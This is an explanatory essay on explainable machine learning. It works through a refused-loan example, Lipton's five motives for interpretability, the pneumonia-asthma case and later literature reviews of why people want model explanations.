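# When and why machine learning decisions need explaining

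## What an explanation of a model's decision is, and who asks for one

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, what treatment to recommend and whether to release a defendant on bail. A model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs is learned from data rather than written by a programmer. The programmer supplies past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure searches for the rule that fits them best. That rule can predict well and still be very hard to follow, even for the programmer. Researchers work on this problem under the names explainable AI and interpretable machine learning, and they have long disagreed about when people need an explanation and what a good one contains.

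An explanation is information that helps a person understand why a model produced an output, or how the model behaves in general. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes explanation as an exchange of information with different stakeholders, meaning the people who build, use or check a model or are affected by its decisions. The definition in *GFGE* (2026) also ties the explanation of a result to a specified question and audience.

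Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, say that an explanation should represent the model accurately and be understandable to people. These requirements conflict. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, point out that anyone can explain a neural network completely by listing all its parameters and operations. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, that list would include about 50 million parameters and ten billion operations for a single picture, and it wouldn't help a reader understand the model. Every usable explanation therefore leaves something out, and its faithfulness is how accurately it still reflects what the model did.

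The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" have no settled meanings. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and academia who were asked to define them. Ten took "explainability" to mean accounting for a model's output, regardless of what happens inside the model, and ten took "interpretability" to mean understanding what happens inside. Others use the words interchangeably. Two plainer distinctions are easier to remember, and a small example shows both.

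### One refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula:

Score = 0.4 × income − 0.5 × missed payments − 2 × debt ratio

Income is in units of €10,000 a year, and the debt ratio is what the applicant owes divided by her yearly income. The bank approves the loan if the score is 0 or above. An applicant with an income of €30,000, one missed payment and a debt ratio of 0.45 scores 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the bank refuses the loan.

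This model is transparent, meaning that a person can follow its workings. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a strict version of this test, in which someone must be able to take the inputs and the weights and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. For this model, that takes a minute. Lipton adds that a linear formula with enough inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

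Many models are hard to follow. The loan model in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. A bank usually needs a post-hoc explanation to tell a customer anything about such a model. A separate method produces this explanation after training, and the model itself remains just as hard to follow.

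The second distinction is between global and local explanations. A global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, as the printed formula does. A local explanation covers a single output, in this case one woman's −0.2. Two forms of local explanation are common in the literature.

**Feature attribution** gives each input a share of the credit or blame, and the size of that share depends on what the applicant is compared with. Reading the shares off the three terms here (income +1.2, missed payments −0.5, debt ratio −0.9) compares the applicant with someone who has no income, no missed payments and no debts, and nobody like that is applying. Mittelstadt and colleagues raise this problem about salary in a loan decision. Working out how much the salary contributed requires comparing it with another salary, and it is unclear which one to use.

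Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, compare with the average. Their method, SHAP, gives each input of a linear model its weight times the difference between the actual value and the average value, provided one treats the inputs as independent. If the bank's average applicant earns €40,000, has 0.5 missed payments and a debt ratio of 0.30, the same refusal looks like this:

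| Input | Her value | Share, measured from zero | Average applicant | Share, measured from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€10,000) | 3 | +1.2 | 4 | −0.40 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Debt ratio | 0.45 | −0.9 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Sum | | −0.2 | | −0.95 |

The average applicant scores 0.75, and 0.75 − 0.95 is again −0.2. Both columns are arithmetically correct, but income is the only factor in her favour in one and the largest factor against her in the other.

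When a model's inputs interact, the effect of adding one depends on which others have already been added. Lundberg and Lee give the example of a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. If the fever is added first, it contributes +5 and the cough then contributes −3. If the cough is added first, the numbers swap. SHAP averages over all the orders, so each symptom gets +1. These values add up to the correct score of 2, but neither symptom changes the score by +1 in either order.

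A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions, and its first example is a refused loan. The two obvious counterfactuals for this applicant are that the bank would have approved the loan if the debt ratio had been 0.35, or if the income had been €35,000. Either change alone would bring the score to exactly 0.

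Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that gets the desired result, so the explanation depends on how one measures "small". They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then asked what would bring one below-average student up to the average. When they measured changes in raw units, the smallest one raised the student's earlier grade average from 3.3 to 4.4 and the exam score from 30.5 to 31.2. When they instead scaled each input by its usual spread, the smallest change for the same student and network left the grade average at 3.3 and raised the exam score to 33.

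Counterfactual explanations also treat each input as if it could change alone, but the loan applicant's income and debt ratio are linked. She owes €13,500, so if she earned more, her debt ratio would fall too, and an income of about €33,000 would have been enough. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and defend it because a causal model of how people's circumstances affect one another is hard to build and harder to convey to a customer. That seems fair up to a point, but the simplification means that "you needed €35,000" describes the formula and is slightly wrong as advice.

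### Five people ask why

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. Mittelstadt and colleagues take this point from a review of psychology and philosophy by Tim Miller, a computer scientist. At the bank, five people can look at the same −0.2 and each have a different alternative in mind.

The applicant wants to know why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it. Wachter and colleagues think an explanation should help someone in her position understand the decision, contest it, and see what would have to change for a better result next time. The two counterfactuals serve the last purpose well, since she can pay off €3,000 of debt or look for a better-paid job. They are less useful for contesting the decision, because neither mentions the missed payment. Without the missed payment she would have scored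 0.3 and got the loan, so she needs to see it in case the record is a mistake. The attribution shows it, and a third counterfactual could too. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several varied counterfactuals, since a single one may be true but involve something the person cannot change. She cannot learn from either form of explanation whether it is reasonable for one missed payment to cancel out €12,500 of income.

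A loan applicant's interests can conflict with the bank's, even where the law requires the bank to explain a refusal. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well. There is some basis for this worry. Paying off debt makes an applicant a safer borrower, but Lipton describes how people improve the debt ratio in their credit rating by asking for higher credit lines and spending as before, which doesn't change their ability to repay.

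The loan officer has to decide whether to go along with the refusal. The attribution helps if he knows something the formula has no input for, such as that she missed the payment while in hospital. He can then see that the missed payment lowered her score by 0.5, more than enough to reverse the outcome. He also needs to know which baseline the bank's software uses, because her income can appear as her main problem under one baseline and her main strength under another. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, would give him a third form of explanation, similar past applicants and what the bank decided about them. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), a study of loan denials, points out that learning about a similar person who was also turned down may help an AI scientist validate a model but does little for the applicant. Neither the attribution nor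 the counterfactuals show how many people who score −0.2 would repay, which is the officer's hardest question.

A developer compares the model's score with the score it should have given. Attribution exposes crude faults well. If someone had typed the debt ratio as 45 instead of 0.45, its share would be −90, an obvious error. Counterfactuals are useful to developers too. Wachter and colleagues observe that the search for the smallest change that flips a decision is essentially the search engineers already run to find inputs that fool an image classifier. But whether 2 is the right weight for the debt ratio depends on how thousands of earlier loans turned out, and an explanation of one refusal doesn't include that information. Banks may put developers first, although public debate tends to picture the applicant as the person who needs an explanation. In interviews for *Exploring Explainable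 AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), one bank named the model's developers as the most important audience for explanations of its consumer-credit system.

A regulator looking for discrimination asks why the bank refuses one group more often than another. Both local explanations are close to useless to her. The formula has no input for sex or ethnicity, so no attribution will assign them a share, and the printed formula confirms only that the bank does not use them directly. That is weak reassurance, because other inputs can act as proxies. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1970s and 1980s. It made no reference to ethnicity but marked down ethnic minorities based on surnames and places of birth. Suppose the bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 500 of 1,000 from another. Each of the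 800 refusals could have a correct and ordinary attribution, and the regulator would see the gap only by comparing approval rates. Wachter and colleagues, who advocate explanations of individual decisions, concede that large-scale statistics are probably better for finding systematic bias.

The economist wants to know why some borrowers default and others repay, and has no interest in this particular loan. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would not tell him. He cannot safely conclude from the weight of −0.5 on missed payments that missed payments lead to default. Lipton explains that a model learns associations, which need not be causes, and that even the sign of a weight can depend on what else is in the formula. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may appear to go with a higher or a lower risk of flu depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak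 immunity. If the bank added an input for recent job loss, the weight on missed payments might shrink to very little, because losing a job can lead to both missed payments and default. The counterfactuals also mislead him, because they describe what would have changed the bank's decision rather than what would have changed whether the borrower repaid.

These five roles come from an invented bank, and people who considered other cases have produced different lists. Tomsett and colleagues discussed several scenarios, including loans, and arrived at six roles. Theirs include the past borrowers whose records trained the model, but have no obvious place for the economist. It therefore matters how a list was made. Some lists, such as Lipton's five motives, are compiled from papers and record what researchers say explanations are for. An argument can show that a need follows from certain premises,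 and a law can establish that somebody has a duty to explain, but neither shows that the explanation does any good. Interviews record what people say they need at work. Ratings show which explanation people prefer once they know its purpose, while experiments test whether it helped them do the task, usually in a simplified setting. Case reports describe a need that arose at least once, but don't show how common it is.

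## The motives Lipton found in the literature up to 2016

By 2016, many machine learning papers called their models interpretable, but few defined the word or explained why the property mattered. In an essay that year, Lipton sorted the reasons given in a selection of these papers into five motives: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. He revised the essay in 2018, and some of the changes are relevant here.

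Lipton thinks all five motives arise because people care about things that a model's test score doesn't capture. Developers usually judge a model on a test set, which is a group of past cases kept out of training. They compare the model's predictions with the known outcomes and compute a score, such as the percentage of correct predictions. If people see a good score and still ask for an explanation, Lipton infers that they want something the score doesn't measure. His example is a hiring model that should find productive employees while also being ethical and legal. An employer may be able to measure productivity, but nobody knows how to write a formula for ethics. O'Reilly's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* gives a similar reason for explaining predictions: people often have intuitions and business knowledge that evaluation metrics miss.

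This inference shows that the score is not enough, but a better score could be the remedy. Suppose a default costs a bank €5,000 and a wrongly refused customer costs it €500. The bank can train its model to minimise the total cost instead of the number of mistakes, with no need for explanations. Lipton accepts this for some problems and recommends richer performance measures, including this kind of cost-sensitive training. Later writers developed the same gap into a general argument about "incompleteness". Each of the five motives therefore raises the question of whether a better measurement could replace an explanation.

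### Four meanings of trust

*Trust in AI* (2022) collects claims that people cannot trust a model without understanding it, from sources including an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Google's advice to developers and Been Kim's 2015 doctoral thesis. Kim, whose thesis was about collaboration between people and machines, wrote that machine learning systems must be transparent to earn experts' trust. One model that Kim built with two colleagues describes each group of cases by a typical member, much as a doctor might describe a disease through a typical patient.

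Lipton finds several possible meanings of "trust" in such claims. Suppose a hospital is considering a model that correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 chest scans in a test.

If trust means confidence that the model will perform well, the test result provides it. Lipton concludes that interpretability would then serve no purpose.

Trust can also be a feeling. A doctor may be more comfortable with a model she understands, even if the understanding has no practical use. A high score may not make her comfortable, but an explanation may, even if the model is poor.

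A third meaning of trust is confidence that the model will do well at what people really want, in the conditions where they will use it. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime so that police chiefs can decide where to send officers. It might predict the records accurately but still reproduce their racial bias, or lead to over-policing and so to more arrests in some neighbourhoods. Testing the model on data from the same records can't reveal either problem.

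Finally, trust can mean being willing to hand over control, and that willingness depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose the hospital's radiologist also reads 950 of the 1,000 scans correctly. If she and the model fail on the same 50 scans, the hospital loses no accuracy by relying on the model. If the model fails on 50 scans that she reads correctly, her supervision is valuable. The model's accuracy is 95% in both situations, so the hospital has to compare the two lists of errors to tell them apart, which it can do without an explanation.

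So accuracy alone provides only the first kind of trust, and measuring accuracy in more detail provides the last. *Trust in AI* goes further, arguing that interacting with the black box is both necessary and sufficient for trust and that interpretability is neither. The case for explanations is strongest for the third kind, where the test set is misleading.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which Lipton cites on trust, is largely about this problem. It introduces LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around that case. LIME was meant to help people decide whether to trust a prediction, choose between models, and find out why a classifier is untrustworthy and improve it. In one experiment, people with no knowledge of machine learning had to choose between two text classifiers. One scored 94% on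 the test set. The other, trained on a cleaned version of the data, was better but scored 88.6%, so anyone going by the test scores would have picked the worse classifier.

### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

Lipton uses "transferability" for a model's ability to work under conditions unlike those in its training data. Developers usually split one collection of cases at random into a training set and a test set, so any peculiarity of the collection appears in both. His main example comes from medicine. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the original episode in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and reanalyzed the data with newer methods.

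In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers tried several kinds of model, including one that learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually put asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight into intensive care, which was so effective that they survived more often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

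An invented example shows why a test set would not expose the danger. Suppose 1,000 patients with asthma get pneumonia and, thanks to intensive care, only 50 of them die. If they had stayed at home, 200 would have died. A model trained on the hospital's records learns that their risk is 5%. This improves its score on the test set, because the asthma patients there also received intensive care and 5% is the correct prediction for them. The hospital then adopts the model and sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. All the asthma patients go home, and 200 of them die.

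The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler model that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers still chose logistic regression because they considered the neural networks too risky for real patients.

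The researchers could have dealt with the asthma problem in a neural network, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried that the network might contain similar patterns that they couldn't see. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, a neural network might then learn that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

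Nobody had shown that the neural network had learned the asthma rule. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it had "certainly" done so, since the rule-based model had, but Caruana's 2017 slides use "probably" instead. The inference is plausible because the pattern was in the data. Their reliance on inference is also consistent with the argument that the researchers had no good way to check.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new type of transparent model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. Like the formula for the refused loan, it adds up a contribution from each input, but each contribution can follow a curve rather than a straight line. Ten more contributions depend on pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. A doctor can read the whole model as 56 graphs. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic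 regression, so transparency did not reduce accuracy on these data.

The asthma pattern reappeared as one of the graphs, which the researchers could remove or redraw so that asthma raised the risk. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, and suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s neural network had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease as well. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based model had not learned rules about them. This supports the original decision, since there were more problems than the one the researchers knew about. It also shows that inspecting one model is an unreliable way to find all the faults in another trained on the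 same data.

The graphs also revealed a quirk in the heart rate records. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients and was never between 40 and 120. Whoever entered the data had apparently coded every normal heart rate as zero.

Doctors could recognize the asthma rule as dangerous because the rule was readable and they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They could easily have missed a harmful pattern that looked medically reasonable. Whether the model needs repair also depends on its purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they normally get, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without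 that care. For the doctor, the repair is worthwhile even if it lowers the model's score on the old test set, as it may well do.

### Credit scores that borrowers can raise

A model can also stop working because people respond to it. Lipton's example is credit scores, which are meant to show how likely someone is to repay a loan. He reports that FICO, which produces such scores, trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. The inputs include the number of late payments, the average age of accounts, the number of accounts in good standing and a debt ratio.

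Suppose the debt ratio compares what a borrower owes on her credit card with her credit limit. If she owes €2,000 and gets her limit raised from €4,000 to €8,000, the ratio falls from 50% to 25% and her score improves. She can also apply for extra accounts she doesn't need, as long as she is likely to get them. Lipton notes that FICO and Experian, another credit-rating company, acknowledge that people can manipulate their ratings and suggest guides for improving them. If many borrowers do this, a low debt ratio no longer identifies the safer ones, and the score predicts repayment less well.

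In the first version of his essay, Lipton writes that these strategies "do not fundamentally change" a person's ability to pay. In the 2018 version, he writes that they "may fundamentally change" it. This looks like an editing slip, because borrowers who became better able to pay would not be gaming the score.

Explanations meant to make a credit-scoring model more robust can have the opposite effect, depending on who gets them. FICO's model is relatively easy to understand, which is part of what makes it easy for borrowers to game. But a lender can use the same transparency to find inputs that borrowers can change without becoming safer customers, then remove them or give them less weight.

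### Looking for causes in a predictive model

Researchers also use models to learn about the world. Lipton gives the example of a simple regression that reveals a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects. Associations are not always causal, but Lipton thinks an interpretable model can still suggest hypotheses for scientists to test.

He cites two papers for this motive. Liu and colleagues (2005) studied how a robot might recognise a person's emotions from bodily signals. By Lipton's account, they favoured regression trees and Bayesian neural networks because these were interpretable and could offer clues about causal links between the signals and emotions. A regression tree applies a series of tests to the inputs to reach a predicted number, so a researcher can see which signals it uses. Athey and Imbens (2015) worked on machine learning methods for estimating causal effects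 that vary from person to person. They aimed to estimate causal effects directly, whereas Liu and colleagues hoped to get hints about causes from a model built for prediction. Lipton adds that methods for inferring causes from observational data rely on strong assumptions.

The pneumonia data show how uncertain such hints are. The graph for age has small jumps in risk at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect retirement, which could have changed people's activity, their health insurance and how soon they went to a doctor. The jump at 86 might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an artefact of the model. A scientist would need other data or an experiment to test these explanations. The curves correctly describe how the present model makes its predictions, but the researchers warn that they could change if someone added or removed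 inputs. The graph is still useful because it makes the jumps visible, and the researchers assume that other accurate models contain similar jumps that nobody has noticed.

*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) interprets the common origin of Lipton's motives as a philosophical position, that interpretations are constructed to serve human purposes rather than to reveal an independent reality. This fits the doctor who wants to feel at ease with a model, but it fits causality less well, because a scientist looking for the causes of an illness wants to find out about an independent reality.

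### A balance sheet for a sore knee

The motive Lipton calls informativeness concerns models that advise people rather than decide for them. He compares such a model to an academic adviser. If a student asks where to publish a paper and the adviser only names a conference, the student can't combine that advice with her own knowledge. His sources for this motive include Huysmans and colleagues (2011), who evaluated how easily people could understand predictive models presented as decision tables, trees and rules.

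A study of knee surgery shows what useful information can look like. O’Kane, Ridgeway and Madigan, in *Statistical Analysis of Clinical Variables to Predict the Outcome of Surgical Intervention*, used the records of 99 patients from a sports medicine clinic to predict who would need an operation. When they trained the model on 66 patients, it was right for 87% of the other 33. It gives every finding a weight, positive if the finding points towards surgery and negative if it points away from it. The doctor adds up the weights and converts the total *w* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−w/100)), so a total of zero means 50%. The study includes this example of a 50-year-old woman:

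| Finding | Weight |
|---|---|
| Knee locks | +172 |
| Knee is unstable | +88 |
| Tenderness on the inner side of the joint | +49 |
| Female | +8 |
| No fluid in the joint | −72 |
| Negative McMurray's test (a test for torn cartilage) | −38 |
| Age 50 | −12 |
| Total | +195 |
| Probability of surgery | 88% |

The weights are most useful when findings conflict. A patient might have tenderness on the inner side of the knee and fluid in the joint, but a negative McMurray's test. The weights for these findings are +49, +85 and −38, which add up to +96, or a 72% chance of surgery. If the knee also locks, the total rises to +268 and the probability to about 94%. If instead the ligament on the inner side is loose, which has a weight of −140, the total drops to −44 and the probability to 39%. O'Kane and colleagues explain that this ligament usually heals without surgery. A doctor who knows something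 that isn't an input to the model can see which finding it affects and adjust her judgement.

Ridgeway, Madigan and colleagues published the method behind this study in 1998, and Lipton cites it as an example of seeking interpretability for the sake of *trust*. But O'Kane and colleagues argue mainly that physicians need to know how much each symptom counts for or against a diagnosis, which falls under informativeness. They also raise transferability. Looseness of the anterior cruciate ligament, which helps stabilise the knee, has the largest weight, +298, partly because two of the clinic's three doctors were surgeons and operated on many such injuries. A clinic without surgeons would treat more of these injuries without an operation, so it would need a model trained on its own patients.

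According to the paper, doctors mainly want to know whether a patient will benefit from surgery. The records show which treatment each patient completed satisfactorily, but nobody knows how those patients would have done with the other one. The balance sheet does not reveal this gap either. The 88% accurately reports the model's prediction, but a doctor could still mistake it for the chance that an operation will help.

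### Fairness and the reasons behind a decision

Courts use models to predict which defendants will commit another crime, and people want to know whether these predictions discriminate by race. Lipton observes that high accuracy or AUC offers little assurance that they don't, so people who want fair models often ask for interpretable ones. His main source is a 2016 paper by Goodman and Flaxman on new European rules and a possible legal right to an explanation.

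An auditor can also compare error rates between groups, or approval rates, as the bank's regulator did. But Lipton points out in the 2018 version of his essay that whether a hiring decision is legal can depend on whether the employer based it, directly or indirectly, on a characteristic such as race. Statistics alone can't settle that, so an auditor who finds a gap between groups still has to find out what produced it.

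In the 2016 version, Lipton says that for someone to contest a decision, the explanation must make clear claims that could be proved false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. "You missed a payment in March" would qualify, provided the bank corrects its decision when the applicant produces a receipt. "Your profile resembles that of customers who defaulted" would not help her much, because she can't check it. Lipton found little interpretability research on contesting decisions. The 2018 version drops this passage, although its new opening describes a refused loan applicant who might want to challenge a flawed premise.

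### Matching the motives to kinds of transparency

Lipton separates transparent models from post-hoc explanations, then divides transparency into three kinds. The strictest, **simulatability**, requires that a person can step through every calculation in a reasonable time. This test can apply to the whole model or to a single case. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endpoints, far too many to study, but following one patient through it takes only 20 questions.

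**Decomposability** means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The 56 pneumonia graphs have this property, even though few doctors could keep all of them in mind. Caruana and colleagues built another model of the same type, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. Usually fewer than 100 of the terms mattered for any one patient, and the program could sort them by size. Linear models can lose decomposability when developers transform the inputs heavily. In Lipton's own work on clinical records, linear models came close to a neural network's performance only when their inputs were heavily transformed.

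**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, training provably reaches a single solution, even on unseen data. Lipton said in 2016 that deep neural networks had no such guarantee. A bank that retrains its model automatically every night would care about this guarantee, but it wouldn't help a customer understand why the bank refused her.

Post-hoc explanations include written reasons, pictures, accounts of what mattered in a particular case, and similar past cases. They let developers keep their most accurate model, but Lipton worries that they can be convincing and wrong. He describes a system in which one model plays a game and another explains its strategy in words. The researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its output may sound right without describing what the first model did. People also give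 misleading explanations. Lipton cites journalists and social scientists who found that American colleges and employers sometimes used virtues such as "leadership" to disguise racial or gender discrimination. In 2018 he also criticized LIME. Before it can explain how a model classifies a picture, someone has to divide the picture into regions, and there is no agreed way to tell which division is correct. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues for models that are interpretable from the start, because their explanations are faithful to what the model computes.

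Lipton doesn't assign these kinds of transparency to the motives, but his definitions and examples suggest the following pairs:

| What someone wants | What could provide it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that the model is accurate | A test score, with no explanation | Whether future cases resemble the test set |
| Trust as a feeling of ease | Simulatability, or a post-hoc explanation the person finds convincing | Whether the model deserves it |
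| Trust that the model serves the real goal | Decomposability | Faults that look reasonable to an expert |
| Trust enough to hand over control | A comparison of the model's errors with people's errors | Cases too rare to appear in the comparison |
| Causality | Decomposability, as a source of hypotheses | Whether the association is causal |
| Transferability | Decomposability to find fragile inputs, and algorithmic transparency for retraining | How people will respond to the model |
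| Informativeness | Decomposability, as in the knee study, or similar past cases | Whether people decide better with it |
| Fairness | Decomposability, and faithful local explanations for contesting a decision | Differences between groups, which require statistics |

Decomposability appears so often because most of the motives involve checking parts of the model against what someone knows about medicine, borrowers or the law. People can only do this if the parts mean something to them. Simulatability, the strictest requirement, isn't essential for any of these purposes.

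### Overlaps, gaps and the limits of reading papers

The five motives overlap a good deal. Lipton puts the asthma case under transferability, but the model failed because it attributed the effect of treatment to asthma, which is a causal problem. Caruana and colleagues also wanted a model that doctors could trust. The police forecasts appear under trust but are just as much about fairness. Informativeness is broad enough to include the other motives, since anyone who asks for an explanation wants useful information.

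The motives can also conflict. Lipton warns that using transparent models to win doctors' trust may hold back improvements in health care if those models predict less well. The pneumonia researchers faced this choice in the 1990s, when logistic regression's AUC on one dataset was 0.09 lower than the neural network's. They chose logistic regression anyway because they couldn't rule out hidden dangers in the neural network. They had considered a clinical trial of the neural networks but didn't run one, so nobody knows which choice would have saved more patients.

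The most obvious omission from Lipton's five motives is troubleshooting. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* names it, along with high-stakes decisions, as one of the two main reasons for wanting an interpretable or explainable model. Papers Lipton cites already showed the need, since Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to improve faulty classifiers, and reading the pneumonia graphs exposed the strange coding of heart rates. Recourse is missing too. The 2018 opening mentions an applicant who wants to strengthen her next application, but none of the five motives covers that aim. Later reviewers extended the list.

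Lipton does not describe how he searched for papers or chose them, so it is hard to tell how much these omissions matter. His essay shows that researchers had given each of these reasons at least once and were using the same word for different things, but not which reasons were common or whether the list is complete. His citations also need checking. For the link between smoking and lung cancer, both versions of the essay cite a 1999 paper whose title is about smoking and Alzheimer's disease. The mistake does not weaken his argument about causality, which needs only an example of an association.

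A critical reading is better at testing general claims, because a single counterexample can be enough. Researchers often said that linear models were more interpretable than neural networks. Lipton could refute this as a general rule, without a representative sample of papers, by pointing to linear models with thousands of inputs or with inputs nobody could understand. But almost everything he read was by people who built or studied models, so he would have needed other evidence to find out whether doctors or borrowers wanted explanations for the reasons researchers gave.

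## Later reviews that sort the reasons by reading many papers

Lipton's essay left open how common each of his five motives was. Later reviewers tried to find out by collecting papers, reading them and assigning each one to one or more categories of purpose. The resulting counts are easy to misread, since a purpose can look rare only because the search left out the papers that mention it.

### Purposes from the age of expert systems

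Nunes and Jannach (2017), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, looked at programs that give advice, from expert systems, which typically apply rules written by specialists, to the recommender systems of online shops. On 12 August 2016 they searched four databases for papers that combined a word such as "explanation" or "justification" with one such as "expert system" or "recommender". The search returned 1,209 papers, of which they kept 217. Of these, 190 presented a technique or tool for producing explanations.

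Nunes and Jannach searched those 190 papers for sentences that indicated what the explanations were for. They found a single purpose in 124 papers and no such sentence in 21. The most common purpose was transparency (explaining how the system works), followed by effectiveness (helping users make good decisions).

Their full list has nine purposes. Five come from Buchanan and Shortliffe's work on expert systems: transparency, trust, persuasion, education and debugging. The other four (effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction and letting users tell the system it is wrong) come from a later list by Tintarev and Masthoff. Debugging, which Lipton left out, was already on Buchanan and Shortliffe's much older list. Explanations in the early systems were often just a log of the rules the program had applied. People without expertise found these logs hard to follow, and often only developers used them.

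None of the nine purposes resembles Lipton's transferability or fairness. One reason may be that specialists had usually entered the knowledge in these programs by hand, so the programs were less likely to pick up misleading patterns from old records. Machine learning accounts for only about a quarter of the decision methods Nunes and Jannach recorded.

They also limited their selection to explanations for end users, usually the people responsible for the final decision, and excluded visualisations that help data scientists understand an algorithm. Developers' reasons for wanting an explanation were therefore unlikely to appear in the counts.

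They also merged labels they considered similar. Buchanan and Shortliffe's "acceptance" became "trust", but a nurse may accept a program because her hospital requires it and still not trust it. They sensibly kept persuasion and effectiveness separate, because the two can conflict. An explanation that makes a camera sound better than it is may persuade a customer to buy it, but it won't help him choose well.

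Most of these papers stated a purpose for explanation but did little to test whether it was achieved. Only 40 of the 190 papers included any evaluation beyond a toy example, and none of the 32 from the 1980s did.

### Trust at the top of one count and near the bottom of another

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, covered about 400 works, with a focus on machine learning. They used the Scopus database to chart the field's growth and sorted the reasons for explanation into nine goals. Their table of goals cites 134 different works, with 111 listed under informativeness, 50 under transferability and only nine under trustworthiness, even though several authors had called trustworthiness the primary aim of an explainable model.

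Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, got nearly the opposite result. They used a term search to find more than 100 peer-reviewed publications that present explainability as indispensable for meeting people's wishes, and drew from them a list of 29 "desiderata", or things people want from a system. Trust has by far the most sources, with 78.

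The difference probably comes from the kinds of papers in each review. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues included many technical papers, such as those on extracting readable rules from a neural network, whose stated aim is usually to learn what the model does internally. Langer and colleagues looked for papers that discuss why people want explanations, and these tend to mention trust. Neither count is wrong, but neither gives a general ranking of the reasons for explaining a model.

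Langer and colleagues also recorded whether each source had tested its claim. For trust, the results were:

| What the source offers | Sources |
|---|---|
| A claim with no empirical investigation | 67 |
| Evidence of a benefit | 2 |
| Mixed evidence | 3 |
| Inconclusive evidence, such as an effect that was not statistically significant | 6 |

Explanations may help even where a result was inconclusive, since a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Still, two clear positive results supported the most common reason in this literature, while 67 papers simply asserted it.

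Langer and colleagues sorted people into users, developers, deployers, regulators and affected parties, such as patients and loan applicants. When a paper didn't specify who wanted something, they chose the group themselves, mostly by common sense. An entry such as "regulators want accountability" may therefore be the reviewers' reasonable guess rather than something regulators said.

### Purposes mixed with properties

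Many of the 29 desiderata are properties of a system, such as robustness, security and usability, and it isn't obvious how an explanation could provide them. Langer and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways to satisfy a desideratum. Suppose a regulator wants a bank's model to be fair. This desideratum is *substantially* satisfied if the model is fair, and *epistemically* satisfied if she can tell whether it is. An explanation that exposes a bias satisfies it epistemically, but the model remains biased until somebody changes it.

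This distinction makes the list much easier to use, because the entries for fairness, robustness, security and legal compliance all become versions of one purpose, checking whether the model has a certain property. Langer and colleagues also claim that explanatory information can help with the epistemic side of every desideratum. If that claim covers explanations of single decisions, it goes too far, because such explanations would not show the bank's regulator the gap in approval rates.

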